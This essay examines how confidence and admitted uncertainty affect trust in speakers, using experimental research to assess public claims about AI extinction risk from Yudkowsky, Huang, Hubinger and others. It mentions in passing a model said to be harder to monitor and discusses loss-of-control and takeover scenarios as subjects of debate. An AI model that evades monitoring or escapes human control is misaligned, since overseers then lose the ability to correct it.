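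In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. The participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves were doing earlier that day. The participants then found the other witness more credible, although the mistakes had nothing to do with the accident.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Children seem to learn to use such evidence fairly late. In four experiments described in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds considered how confident informants were and how often they were right, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

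### What happens when checking has a price

Both accounts predict that people will believe a confident stranger, but they differ on what happens once people can see how often the stranger is right. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun suspected that the outcome depends on how easily people can check the stranger's accuracy.

In Study 1, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. After each participant made a first estimate, an advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be correct. The participant could then revise the estimate.

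The researchers invented four advisors and assigned each participant one at random. Two were confident, claiming to be 95% sure on average, and two were unsure, averaging 30%. In each pair, one advisor was right about the first five people and the other was wrong about all five, usually by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight each time. For the last five photographs, all the advice was correct, and participants were not told how confident the advisor was or what the true weights were.

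Participants then rated their advisor's credibility on a scale of 1 to 5. For accurate advisors, confidence raised the average rating from 3.67 to 4.00. For inaccurate advisors, it lowered the rating from 2.84 to 2.23, so the confident advisors who had been wrong came last. Sah and colleagues also measured how much influence the advice had:

*change in the participant's estimate ÷ distance between the first estimate and the advice*

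On average, people moved their guesses 84% of the way towards the estimates of accurate advisors and 54% of the way towards those of inaccurate ones. For example, someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 160 had moved 50% of the way. The advisor's confidence made no clear difference to how far people moved.

In Study 2, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. Some received free feedback on their advisor, some received none, and others could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned only two tickets. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice.

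| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free (Study 1) | 67% | 71% |
| Free (Study 2) | 72% | 63% |
| None (Study 2) | 93% | 60% |
| Available at a price (Study 2) | 77% | 54% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, confident advisors had much more influence whether or not they were right, because participants had no way to tell. Participants rated these advisors less credible (3.54) than confident advisors whom free feedback had shown to be right (4.41), but they followed the advice of both about equally closely.

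When people had to pay for feedback, they checked a confident advisor on an average of only 0.63 photographs out of five, compared with 1.58 for an unsure one. Following a 95% claim further than a 30% claim is reasonable if you think both speakers are well calibrated, but it also means losing more when the confident speaker is wrong, so checking the confident advisor was worth more. Among people who never bought feedback, those with a confident advisor moved 83% of the way toward the advisor's answer, and those with an unsure one moved 42%. Buyers showed no such difference, but the feedback may not be the reason, because people who chose to buy it may have been warier from the start.

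The paper's test statistics imply that confidence explained only about 7% of the variation in how far people moved when they had no feedback, whereas accuracy explained about 15% in Study 1. The advice was also written, so these experiments show the effect of confidence stated as a number, not of a commanding voice.

Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident advisor even though they got feedback. Sah and colleagues point out that the two financial advisors always predicted the same direction. If one gave a stock a 65% chance of rising and the other gave it 80%, and it rose, the second looked more accurate. Students could have noticed the overconfidence only by comparing the probabilities with the results over all 24 predictions. In Price and Stone's third experiment, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made. Anyone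 who judges an AI forecaster by one striking success can likewise mistake overconfidence for accuracy.

### Confidence as a commitment

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) propose in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confidence persuades people because it is one way for speakers to commit to a message. A speaker who commits accepts a penalty if the message turns out to be unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to accept it. In their experiments, people followed a confident speaker over an unconfident one who gave the same advice, but trusted the unconfident speaker more once the advice turned out to be bad. Trust fell less after bad advice when people had followed a speaker because of the speaker's competence. The confident speakers apparently lost trust for having sounded sure as well as for being wrong.

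How much a speaker risks by sounding sure depends on how likely listeners are to discover a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speaker gains one unit of influence by sounding sure and loses ten if caught in a mistake. If listeners discover every mistake, the speaker gains on average from sounding sure only when the chance of being wrong is below 10%. If they discover half, the threshold rises to 20%. If they discover only one in 20, the expected loss is never more than half a unit, so the speaker gains on average by sounding sure even about a claim they know to be false. Listeners can then learn very little from the speaker's confidence.

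Speakers can also lower the risk by showing confidence in their manner. In an experiment from *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some read statements from two candidates, one of whom claimed to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round, while the other expected to be below average. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One candidate sprawled across the chairs and spoke in a confident voice, and the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

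At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. After they learned that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one.

Tenney and colleagues think this is because people can deny that they meant anything by their posture. In a later experiment, all participants watched the same silent performances, in which one man nodded and tapped briskly at a tablet and another hesitated. Some participants believed the men were doing the emotion task. After the bad scores, the brisk man lost his advantage with this group, and 53% chose the hesitant man. Participants who thought the men had been rating products online saw no conflict between the confidence and the scores, and 63% stayed with the brisk man. So people do punish a confident manner if they can connect it to a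 claim that turned out to be false.

A speaker can sound calm or grave without making a claim that events could refute. A campaigner can speak gravely about what AI "could" do without saying that it will happen. An executive who talks calmly about safety, but never says that any particular model is safe, has nothing to retract after an accident.

### Does the confidence fit the evidence?

Listeners can sometimes judge a speaker's confidence before events prove the speaker right or wrong, by asking what it is based on. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested whether people take that basis into account. Their 108 participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident who identified the same man as a passenger, one with confidence and one without. At first, 63% believed the confident witness over the other. That fell to 22% when participants learned that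 both had identified the wrong man. It returned to 63% when they learned that he had an identical twin who was friends with the driver, which made the mistake understandable.

In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses had identified the right man. When participants learned this, the share who believed the confident witness rose from 65% to 74%. Participants then learned that the passenger had had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face and the confident one had been right only by luck. The share fell to 49%, and the confident witness's average credibility, on a scale of 1 to 6, dropped from 4.79 to 3.43.

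This is encouraging for anyone judging AI safety claims, because you can ask a speaker for evidence today even if the outcome is decades away. But the participants had an easier task. The experimenters told them exactly what the witnesses could have seen, and everyone understands that you can't recognise a face from behind. Only a specialist can tell whether a laboratory's tests justify its confidence in a safeguard, though a non-expert can more often spot when a speaker offers no evidence, or evidence for a different claim.

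### How soon would anyone find out?

AI safety claims range from ones like the weight estimates with free feedback to ones on which nobody may ever get feedback.

| Claim | When feedback would come | How clear it would be | What an overconfident speaker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next model will score above 50% on a named test | Within weeks or months | Very clear, if the testers publish the score | Prompt embarrassment |
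| This safeguard will stop attackers | Perhaps within days | Clear if someone gets through, but never conclusive if nobody does | A real penalty for promising that it would hold, but little for saying that it would fail |
| AI-run attacks will black out a large city before 2030 | Within about three years | Fairly clear, though people may dispute whether AI ran the attack | A penalty, if people remember who said it |
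| There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2040 | Over many years | Neither outcome would show that the number was wrong | Almost nothing |
| AI will cause human extinction by 2030 | By 2030 | Clear only if the claim is false | Public embarrassment for someone who predicts it, but none for someone who denies it |
| If anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die | Not until someone builds it | Clear only if people survive and agree that the system was superhuman | Nothing for now |

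The penalty weakens as feedback gets slower, partly because listeners forget who made a claim and speakers change jobs or retire. It also weakens when a speaker leaves out the date or uses a word like "could". Coxon's warning, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), was about what AI "could" do by the end of the decade, so it may have been true even if everyone is still alive in 2031.

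If AI kills everyone by 2030, nobody will be left to blame the people who confidently denied it would happen or to credit those who confidently predicted it. Fear of embarrassment should therefore make people cautious about predicting extinction by a particular date, but not about denying it. People who warn of extinction without giving a date are also protected, because a safe year doesn't rule out disaster in the next. This doesn't make either side's claim less likely to be true, but it does mean that listeners should give little weight to how sure a speaker sounds.

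A lesser disaster could still embarrass someone who had dismissed all danger, and steady progress in controlling advanced systems could embarrass someone who had called control hopeless. But people could interpret such events differently, and confident people on both sides would probably claim they had been right.

### A confident warning and a confident dismissal

One of the most confident warnings is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). They support it with theoretical arguments, scenarios and analogies. They argue that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025), and that the AI would then defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

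The chess comparison supports part of the argument well. It shows that a system can be so much better than people at a contest that the result is not in doubt. It doesn't show that AI systems and people would end up in such a contest, or that chess skill is a good guide to what would decide a war, so the case also depends on the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a book with this title should be full of evidence and is not. They have an interest in the answer, since they work on AI and say that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, but a reader can check what kind of support the book offers. Evidence about systems that nobody has built has to be indirect, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to rely on theory but also a reason to be less than certain of the conclusion.

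Yudkowsky and Soares are also careful about what they commit to. According to a review published by Lawfare, they are confident in their thesis but spend little time on how soon human-level AI might arrive. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites a more specific claim Yudkowsky once made, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer could hold that claim against him because it had a date, but added that a person can be overconfident and still be right.

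Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, dismissed such warnings in September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation. He said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). In an interview with CBS News, he called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*). He reasoned, according to Kumar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*, that the risks are manageable and that companies should make their products secure before releasing them. He also suggested that the people issuing warnings had ulterior motives (Joshua Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

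These reasons don't support a figure of zero. Whether the risks are manageable is in dispute, and saying that companies should make products secure is not evidence that they will. The warnings could also be true even if the people giving them had ulterior motives. The date Huang gave does make his claim easier to defend, since a person could think AI very dangerous in the long run and still doubt that it could kill everyone in the next few years. But that only supports a low number. If Huang meant 0% literally, no evidence could change his mind, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. He more likely meant that the danger was too small to worry about.

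Two days after Huang's 0% figure was reported, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quoted him as saying that predictions of doom "are hurtful". That may be a reason to stop making them, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

After watching television clips of Sam Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) that all three spoke with "perfect conviction". Huang had said that companies would not release products until they were safe. Marcus replied that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than the model before it. Sanders had said that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus answered that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war rest on two bombed cities, many weapons tests and a count of the warheads, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. The nuclear estimate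 therefore has better support, but AI could still be more dangerous. Marcus himself then wrote that he was "pretty confident" that at least 85% of the planet would support shutting down or even bombing data centres after an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19, but he gave no source for the figure.

### When confidence is still informative

According to the Psychonomic Society's *Black-and-white?*, most researchers who study eyewitnesses now think that a witness's confidence indicates accuracy under the right conditions. They used to advise police and courts to disregard it. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police conduct an identification properly, witnesses with high initial confidence are surprisingly accurate, and that those with low initial confidence often make mistakes. Initial confidence matters because a witness can become surer later for reasons unrelated to memory, such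 as hearing that the police agree.

A safety tester's notes from straight after a test are probably more informative than what the same person says after months of defending the result. The pressure to persuade can change what people believe as well as what they say. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, van der Weele and Schwardmann report an experiment in which people deceived themselves into greater confidence when they could profit by persuading others, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. A company founder or campaigner may therefore be sincere but overconfident.

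Speakers also choose how much confidence to show. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky said that people have long avoided sounding alarmist and that someone has to say what is happening. Coxon claimed that many AI executives soften their fears in the press to sound sensible. If both are right, the difference a listener hears between a blunt author and a measured executive may come from their choices about tone.

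Confidence is stronger evidence when it comes from people who have often had the chance to find out that they were wrong. Sah and colleagues cite weather forecasters as advisors whose past accuracy is easy to assess. An engineer who attacks safeguards every week is in a similar position, because the attacks either work or fail. Suppose such an engineer says "I'm sure this will break" about 80% of the safeguards that do break and 20% of those that don't. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a listener who thought a safeguard had a 50% chance of breaking should raise that to 80% after hearing it. If a colleague says the same about 80% of the safeguards that break and 80% of those that don't, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50%. Nobody has had this kind of practice with human extinction, so a person who is always right about safeguards may be no better than others at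 judging whether AI will kill everyone.

A listener who doesn't know a speaker's record can at least notice whether the speaker's confidence varies. Some listeners already distrust unvarying certainty. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation was highly certain. AISI's reports on the Zero Energy tests are a good example of confidence that varies with the evidence. They are definite about the runs the testers watched, but cautious about how the models would perform with their safeguards engaged.

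## Are speakers penalised for admitting uncertainty about AI risk?

An expert who admits doubt where the evidence is thin deserves more trust than one who hides it, but may get less if listeners treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on this, many about health, climate or official statistics. Most found a small penalty or none, and the result depends partly on how the speaker expresses the doubt.

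### Four ways to be unsure

Someone describing an AI safeguard could express uncertainty in any of these ways:

| Form of uncertainty | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Numerical range | Between 2% and 8% of attacks will get through. |
| Verbal hedge | About 5% of attacks will get through, but there is some uncertainty about that figure. |
| Gap in knowledge | Nobody has tested the safeguard against attackers who have months to prepare. |
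| Disagreement among experts | Two testing teams say the safeguard works, and a third says it doesn't. |

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments by the type of uncertainty in the message. They conclude that giving ranges and probabilities either made people trust a message more or had no clear effect. A 1995 paper in their table is a partial exception, because it found that ranges raised trust in a source but lowered people's opinion of its expertise. Admitting a gap in knowledge had mixed results. Reporting disagreement had the worst results, with most of the negative effects in the review and no positive ones.

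Disagreement differs from other forms of uncertainty because it implies that some experts or evidence contradict the claim, so a listener who becomes less sure after hearing about it isn't necessarily being unfair. But people may also think less of the experts themselves. In an experiment from *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people read about a medicine from sources that were either vague or contradicted each other. On average, they rated the vague sources' credibility at 49 and the contradictory sources' at 38. Both ratings were higher when the sources were doctors, but the gap was still 11 points. Hinton and LeCun may likewise both lose credibility by disagreeing about AI, even if one of them is right. But the effect varies by topic. In an earlier experiment, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that disagreement did some damage to messages about climate change but not to messages about food labelling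 or dangerous machinery.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

Stating uncertainty in words can reduce trust more than giving a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report barely changed with the range and fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the sentence.

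In three further experiments, neither the verbal hedge nor the range significantly lowered trust in the source. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the verbal hedge had a small negative effect on that trust and the range had almost none. They also tested ranges on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the main figure of 3.9% thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

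Some of the lost trust in the number is reasonable, because people should rely less on a figure once they learn it may be wrong. The speaker would be penalised for honesty only if people also thought worse of the speaker for telling them.

People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no less certain than people who read "116,000" did, so adding a single cautious word to an AI safety claim may not make it seem less certain. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was also did not change significantly, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with.

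Most AI risk estimates are about the future, where people might expect uncertainty and forgive it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,309 people in the UK during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, and others read that about 591 a day would die in the next week. Adding a range did not significantly lower trust in either number or its source, even when the forecast's range was as wide as 371 to 1,081. A verbal hedge lowered trust in the numbers but not in the source. In a study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, the hedge did lower trust in the source, but only by about an eighth of a point on a seven-point scale.

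### When more uncertainty stops helping

Lauren Howe and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that sea levels would rise about four feet over the next century, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Some people also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. The share who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in this group. Giving only the worst case did not have this benefit, so people who describe an AI catastrophe without saying how well things might go may not gain trust either.

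Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among people who had seen both the best and worst cases, this removed the gain in trust and left trust 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. Gustafson and Rice class the combined effect as non-significant, so the extra statement probably cancelled the benefit without doing much further harm. The statement added a danger as well as a doubt, and readers may have been reacting to either. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* concludes that too much uncertainty backfires, which goes a little further than a single example can support.

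Forecasts about advanced AI are usually more like forecasts of storm surge than of sea level. Nobody has a well-tested model that gives a best and a worst case, so an honest expert may have to say that the range itself is a guess.

### Is there a penalty overall?

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that any average penalty is small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Disagreement and technical uncertainty, such as ranges, had no effect on credibility but made attitudes towards the subject slightly less favourable, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so these are very small. The result for technical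 uncertainty also counts against Gustafson and Rice's conclusion that ranges never do harm.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies individually found no effect. Only seven of the 28 had no major methodological problems, but the result was the same for those seven. Most studies used fictitious speakers, so they are weaker evidence about a well-known scientist whom listeners already like or distrust.

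An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Admitting uncertainty can also have both effects on one listener. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* suggests that it may make a speaker seem more honest but less able, which would help with one condition of a reliable informant, benevolence, and hurt with the other, competence.

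The effect of admitting uncertainty also depends on what listeners already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), about 600 Americans rated the safety of Covid-19 vaccines, then read either that the vaccines were linked to facial paralysis or that they were not. Half of the statements explicitly admitted uncertainty. The admission lowered people's trust when the statement agreed with what they already believed and raised it when the statement contradicted their beliefs. A second experiment, with 1,001 people and statements about extreme weather, had the same result.

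If AI is similar, adding a caveat will make people who fear AI trust a warning less and a reassurance more. It will have the opposite effect on sceptics. A campaigner speaking to supporters, or a company speaking to enthusiastic investors, then has a reason to leave caveats out, although caveats would help them with an audience that disagrees.

Admitting uncertainty early can also help a speaker keep people's trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research by Batteux and colleagues on how trust in a government representative changes when a vaccine turns out to be less effective than officials had said. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people who had heard from the start that the effectiveness figure was uncertain. In *When evidence changes*, an 800-person experiment by Dries, McDowell and colleagues also found that admitting uncertainty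 protects against a loss of trust when findings change.

In most of these experiments, each person read only one message, which makes the results easier to reconcile with the appeal of confident speakers. On television, an expert who gives a range may be sitting next to someone who says the risk is zero, and the range may then look weak by comparison.

### Evan Hubinger's estimate

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X about the chance that AI would kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*). According to Gaydio, he also wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that build smarter versions of themselves.

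Hubinger admitted uncertainty by giving a probability. If he meant a figure not far above 10%, he thought humanity would probably survive the decade. But few people seem to have found his statement tentative. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. Coxon's resignation post was already spreading, and Axios says it became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. Hubinger's uncertainty didn't stop people listening, though nobody can say how they would have reacted if he had predicted extinction outright.

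The estimate became a little firmer as it spread. CBS News kept "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped both "more than" and "I personally think". In his summary, Maxwell also writes that the estimate applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's quoted sentence and would change what the number means. Hubinger's own wording is ambiguous too, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is different from a 10% chance that it will. Most readers understood the second, which is probably what he meant.

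Readers can't tell from the estimate what to do. Forlini (2026) makes this complaint about Coxon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, arguing that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question. It is fair to ask someone who wants action for a plan, but lacking one is no evidence that the danger is small, just as a doctor can diagnose a disease that nobody knows how to treat.

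Other people's figures vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Hinton at between 10% and 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". LeCun agrees that any guess is wild, but says an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. This is also an estimate, and LeCun gives no better basis for it than the others give for theirs.

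### Are the probabilities worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of a species building something cleverer than itself. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from observations and the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think people make it look more solid than it is by attaching a number to it.

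Forecasters can show good judgement by being right about other things, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work well for very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in 10,000. There is about a 99% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. So a record with no disasters is only about 2.7 times as likely if the forecaster exaggerated the risk a hundredfold as if the forecaster was right.

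They also argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts what people can do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason, even when it is stated as a precise number.

Scott Alexander had defended probabilities of this kind a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that a number expresses a belief more clearly than a phrase such as "fairly unlikely", and that it doesn't have to show how much its author knows. Someone can say 50% about a coin they have tossed a thousand times or about a question they have never considered. He also pointed out that some people are demonstrably good at estimating the probability of one-off events.

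These positions are more compatible than they look. Hubinger's number is useful for finding out what Hubinger thinks, since "I'm quite worried" could mean 1% or 60%. If, as Alexander argues, a number needn't reflect much information, governments also have a reason not to treat it as a measurement. The harder objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to write down a number. Doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is unlikely enough or the available measures are bad enough, and someone has to decide whether either is true.

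In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor still rejected probability estimates of AI risk, but recommended policies that would help under a wide range of assumptions. They favoured funding research to reduce the uncertainty and making society more resilient, for instance by improving its defences against cyberattacks. They opposed drastic restrictions on who may build advanced AI, which they thought could make matters worse by concentrating power. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close will object that resilience is little use against a system that can outwit everyone. That disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and better probability estimates alone would not settle it.

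### How an international report describes what nobody knows

The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts write for governments, takes a different approach from Hubinger's. Its first edition, published in January 2025, gave no probability of its own that people would lose control of AI. It said experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause this, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

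This wording lets a non-expert see where experts stop agreeing, which a single averaged number would hide. But it leaves out how many experts held each view and how good their reasons were, so readers can easily pick the view they prefer. It also exposes readers to expert disagreement, the form of uncertainty that had the worst effects in Gustafson and Rice's review.

Axios reported in September that the 2026 edition again said today's systems weren't capable of making humanity lose control. The report was seven months old by then, so "today's systems" meant those of early 2026 or before. Even a careful statement about current systems can become unreliable if people keep repeating it.

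The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is good may choose useless or harmful measures, but those that wait may be unprepared when the danger arrives.

### "They are unsure, so we need not act"

Many people treat an expert's uncertainty as a reason to wait. Historians have described how a few scientists, whom they call "merchants of doubt", delayed concern about global warming by stressing that the science was uncertain. But uncertainty about a danger means it may be greater than the best estimate as well as smaller.

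Whether to act depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a precaution costs 20 and fully prevents a loss of 1,000. Without it, the expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by 1,000. The precaution therefore pays if

*probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%*

If experts say the risk is between 3% and 10%, the expected loss is between 30 and 100. The precaution is worth its cost anywhere in that range, so there is no need to wait until the experts agree. If they say 0.5% to 10%, the expected loss is between 5 and 100, and the range doesn't settle the matter. The answer also depends on the price of the precaution and on how well it works:

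| Precaution | Pays above a risk of | If the risk is 3% to 10% | If the risk is 0.5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 20, prevents the whole loss | 2% | Worth it | Unsettled |
| Costs 4, prevents the whole loss | 0.4% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Costs 20, prevents half the loss | 4% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Costs 120, prevents the whole loss | 12% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The last row shows that a person can accept an alarming estimate and still reasonably reject a particular precaution.

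When the size of a risk is uncertain, it may be worth paying for a study to narrow the range. Suppose the true risk is either 0.5% or 10%, and both seem equally likely. Taking the precaution immediately costs 20. If a study could reveal the true risk first, you would pay 20 if the risk was 10% and accept an expected loss of 5 if it was 0.5%, an average of 12.5. The study is therefore worth up to 7.5, provided it finishes before the disaster can happen.

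People in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments hardly noticed how wide a range was. This matters because both ranges in the table sound like "up to 10%", but only one of them is enough to decide whether to pay 20.

What the uncertainty is about also matters. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes trials in which people were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves against Covid-19 after reading that the evidence for doing so was uncertain. That can be sensible, because a precaution that may not work is worth less. Likewise, doubt about whether an AI safety law would work is a reason to hesitate over that law, but not to think AI is safe.

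Real decisions about AI are much less clear-cut than the example. Nobody knows how much society would lose from a long pause in AI development or how much of the danger it would remove, and people disagree about how bad human extinction would be. The calculation can still show which of these questions a disagreement depends on.

### Making too much of a number

The opposite mistake is to treat any risk above zero as decisive. In the example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 0.001, which doesn't justify spending 20. Treating extinction as an infinite loss, as some people do, would justify any precaution against any imaginable catastrophe, because an infinite loss multiplied by even a tiny probability is still infinite. This reasoning can't help anyone decide whether to ban AI, because it also supports not banning it. A ban might have a one-in-a-million chance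 of causing extinction, say by driving research into secret laboratories or by delaying a defence against some future plague.

Most people who worry about AI don't argue from bare possibility alone. Under the forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a commenter said there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. Someone replied that AI had recently progressed surprisingly fast and that many experts take the prospect seriously. These reasons for thinking the probability is more than tiny may be weak or strong, but a reader can examine them.

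People can also mistake an invented number for a measurement. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 0.01% chance of survival, a hundredth of what 99% would leave, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish the two estimates. A calculation can make the problem harder to see. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and somebody guesses that each has a 70% chance given the ones before, multiplying the guesses gives 16.8%. That looks precise, but if each guess could as easily have been 50% or 90%, the answer could be anything from 3% to 59%. A sceptic can make the same mistake by adding steps until the product is close to zero.

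A non-expert who hears a speaker give a number for AI risk can ask what would have to change for it to be half as large. A speaker who has counted cases or run tests should be able to answer. Otherwise, the number is an opinion and deserves as much weight as the speaker's other opinions on the subject.

### Telling informative uncertainty from evasion

Some speakers use uncertainty to make sure they can never be wrong. They can talk only about what AI "could" do, or add a condition that no outcome would test. An executive who says the risks are manageable "with appropriate safeguards" will be right whatever happens, because if there is an accident, the safeguards were not appropriate.

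Listeners don't seem to penalise speakers for using vague words. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which words such as "may" and "possibly" did not affect how credible a statement seemed, much as "estimated" had no effect in the unemployment experiments. If anything, speakers are penalised slightly when they say outright that they are unsure. Someone who wants to protect their reputation will therefore do better by saying "may" than by saying honestly what they don't know.

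An informative statement rules something out. "Between 2% and 8% of attacks will get through" will look wrong if half of them do. Hubinger's "more than 10%" rules out low estimates and, if well founded, would justify the precaution that costs 20. But it has no upper limit, so it would fit a true risk of 11% or 90%, and it can't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 30%.

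It also helps if the speaker says where the doubt lies. Hubinger did this when he separated present models from a future superintelligence, so listeners know that a safe year with today's chatbots wouldn't count against him. "More research is needed" is less useful unless the speaker says which research, and which results would make them more or less worried. Someone who can't name any result that would change their mind is not really uncertain, even if they sound modest. A tester could name one by saying they would stop trusting a safeguard if any team got past it in under a week.

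Finally, a listener can check whether the speaker applies the same doubt to convenient claims. When critics call its next model dangerous, a company may say nobody can predict what the model will do, and then promise investors that it will transform medicine. If nobody can predict what the model will do, the company can't know that it is safe either. A campaigner may say nobody understands how AI systems work, and then describe in detail how one will kill us.

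## What do past predictions and false alarms tell us?

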